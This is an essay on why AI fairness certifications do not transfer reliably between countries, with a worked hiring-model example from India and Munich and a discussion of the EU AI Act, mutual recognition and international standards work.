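Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt, John Miller and Ludwig Schmidt showed how much differences between populations matter in *Retiring Adult* (2021). They built replacements for the old UCI Adult dataset from a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using records of about 1.7 million people from every state. They trained models on residents of one state and tested them on residents of other states.

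The models' accuracy and the gap in true positive rates between Black and white people both varied considerably from state to state. The researchers then adjusted each model to equalize its error rates across racial groups in the state where they had trained it. This didn't reliably equalize them in other states, and the researchers describe the results of moving a model between states as unpredictable.

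These states use the same survey questions and fall under the same federal discrimination law. Differences between India and Germany are probably at least as large, although the study doesn't measure them. Within India, too, a loan model that passes on applicants from Delhi could fail on applicants from Bihar, so a national certificate would need test records from the regions where lenders will use the model.

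Jessica Schrouff and colleagues later found similar problems in medicine. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), they studied models for skin conditions and hospital records. A model that was fair at one site was not reliably fair at another. Several features of the data usually changed at once, so it was hard to correct a model for the new site by adjusting for a single difference.

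*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Jiashuo Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines what changes in data between places. A new population may contain more people of one kind, such as graduates. Or the link between a person's record and the outcome may change, so that the same degree predicts a high income in one state but not in another. The second kind of change was more common in the tables of records they studied. It is also harder to deal with, because a laboratory can correct for having too few graduates in its sample but can't infer from local records how a degree relates to income elsewhere.

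### An Indian report for a buyer in Munich

Suppose a developer in Bengaluru sells a model that shortlists software engineers. A Delhi laboratory tests it on Indian applicants and finds that it selects 77% of suitable men and 74% of suitable women. The 3-point gap is well within a limit of 10 points, and the developer offers the report to an employer in Munich.

The model happens to select 80% of suitable applicants with continuous careers and 50% of those with a career break, whatever their sex. In the Indian test, 10% of the men and 20% of the women had taken a break. Among the Munich employer's applicants, the share is 10% for men and 50% for women:

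| Suitable applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian test | 77% | 74% | 3 points | Pass |
| Munich employer | 77% | 65% | 12 points | Fail |

The laboratory made no mistake, and the model hasn't changed. The employer can't foresee the failure from the 3-point gap alone, but if the report also gives the selection rates for people with and without career breaks, the employer can combine them with its own figures to predict the 12-point gap. Detailed results are therefore much more useful abroad than a certificate or a single score.

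The prediction still assumes that the model treats a German career break like an Indian one. German résumés may describe parental leave differently, and the names of German qualifications may be missing from the model's training data. The employer should treat the calculation as a warning and test the model on past applicants to the company before using it.

The groups compared also differ between countries. An Indian report might compare castes. EU employment law doesn't name caste as a protected category, although a court might treat it as part of ethnic origin. The law does cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. If the report has no figures for age or disability, the employer would have to make those two comparisons from scratch.

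The legal test also differs. A European court asks whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer can justify it. EU law sets no general percentage below which a gap is acceptable, so passing under an Indian limit of 10 points wouldn't establish that a system is lawful in the EU. A regulator that wanted to accept the Indian result would still have to explain why India's limit should apply to German applicants.

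| Part of the Indian report | Use in Munich |
|---|---|
| Evidence of the laboratory's competence | Usable, once accreditors cover fairness tests |
| Test code and reference cases | Usable, if both sides define the metrics in the same way |
| Report format | Usable, with added fields for local groups and settings |
| Counts for each kind of applicant | Useful for predicting problems |
| Pass or fail | Not usable without a new test on local applicants and a local rule |

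The employer could also hire the Delhi laboratory to do the second test. This would resemble Phase I of the APEC arrangement, in which a laboratory tests against the importing country's rules. But European law restricts sending applicants' personal data to countries such as India. It would be simpler for the laboratory to send its code to the employer, rather than receive the product as it does with routers. The code and the model could then run on a computer in Munich, and only the totals for each group would be sent back.

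### What European law allows

An employer in Munich can consider an Indian fairness report when buying a hiring system, even without a recognition agreement. The developer can also use the report as evidence in its own assessment under the EU's AI Act, because the Act doesn't require a notified body to assess hiring systems. But Article 10 requires the data used to develop and test a high-risk system to reflect the place and setting where people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. Indian records alone would be weak evidence that the system meets this requirement for use in Munich. A developer based outside the EU would also need an authorised representative there, much as a foreign router maker needs one in India.

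Recognition matters for systems that do need a notified body, such as some remote face recognition systems. Article 39 lets an assessment body from outside the EU assess these systems if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. An Indian laboratory, however good, couldn't qualify until India's government concluded such an agreement. It would then assess systems against European rules, as German certifiers assess radio equipment against American rules.

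A recital to the EU AI Act asks the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. None covering AI was publicly known by early December 2026. Governments have taken more limited steps. In 2023, for example, Singapore and the United States published a mapping between their voluntary AI frameworks, which helps companies see where the requirements overlap but doesn't oblige either government to accept the other's test results.

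The delay is understandable, since countries usually need tests in place before they can recognise each other's results. APEC's text calls confidence in the other side's competence an "essential precondition", and lists traceable measurements, calibrated instruments and qualified inspectors as grounds for it. It suggests that countries build this confidence by auditing jointly and comparing their laboratories' results. For AI fairness, two countries could start with a proficiency test on a shared model, long before they discuss certificates.

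### Work on common methods

Agarwal and Nene argue that certification needs to work across different regulatory systems, and list several international standards that could help. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, covers ways to measure how well a model sorts cases into classes. If laboratories used the same definitions of true and false positives, a German reader could interpret an Indian report without checking the code. But the standard concerns performance and doesn't specify which groups to compare.

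The International Telecommunication Union has written methods that many countries use. Agarwal and Nene cite its Recommendation Y.3162, which grades how intelligently software manages parts of a mobile network. This is a shared test procedure for AI, but what it measures doesn't depend on caste, sex or local employment patterns. The union's draft on voice chatbots is more relevant to fairness because it lists India's Bias Index and Fairness Score. Adopting those scores internationally would first require choosing between the two published Bias Index formulas.

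IEEE is developing P8000.1, a broader method for scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems. It would produce seven separate scores, including one for "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", and is meant to support rating services and certification. The method could apply to a component or a complete system, at any stage from development to use. The working group approved the first draft in April 2026.

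The draft's stated purpose includes choosing criteria to suit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values. This makes the method easier for many countries to adopt, without falsely implying that they agree about fairness. But two systems, one assessed in India and the other in Germany, could receive the same fairness score against different criteria. A foreign buyer would need to see the criteria and the test population before comparing the scores.
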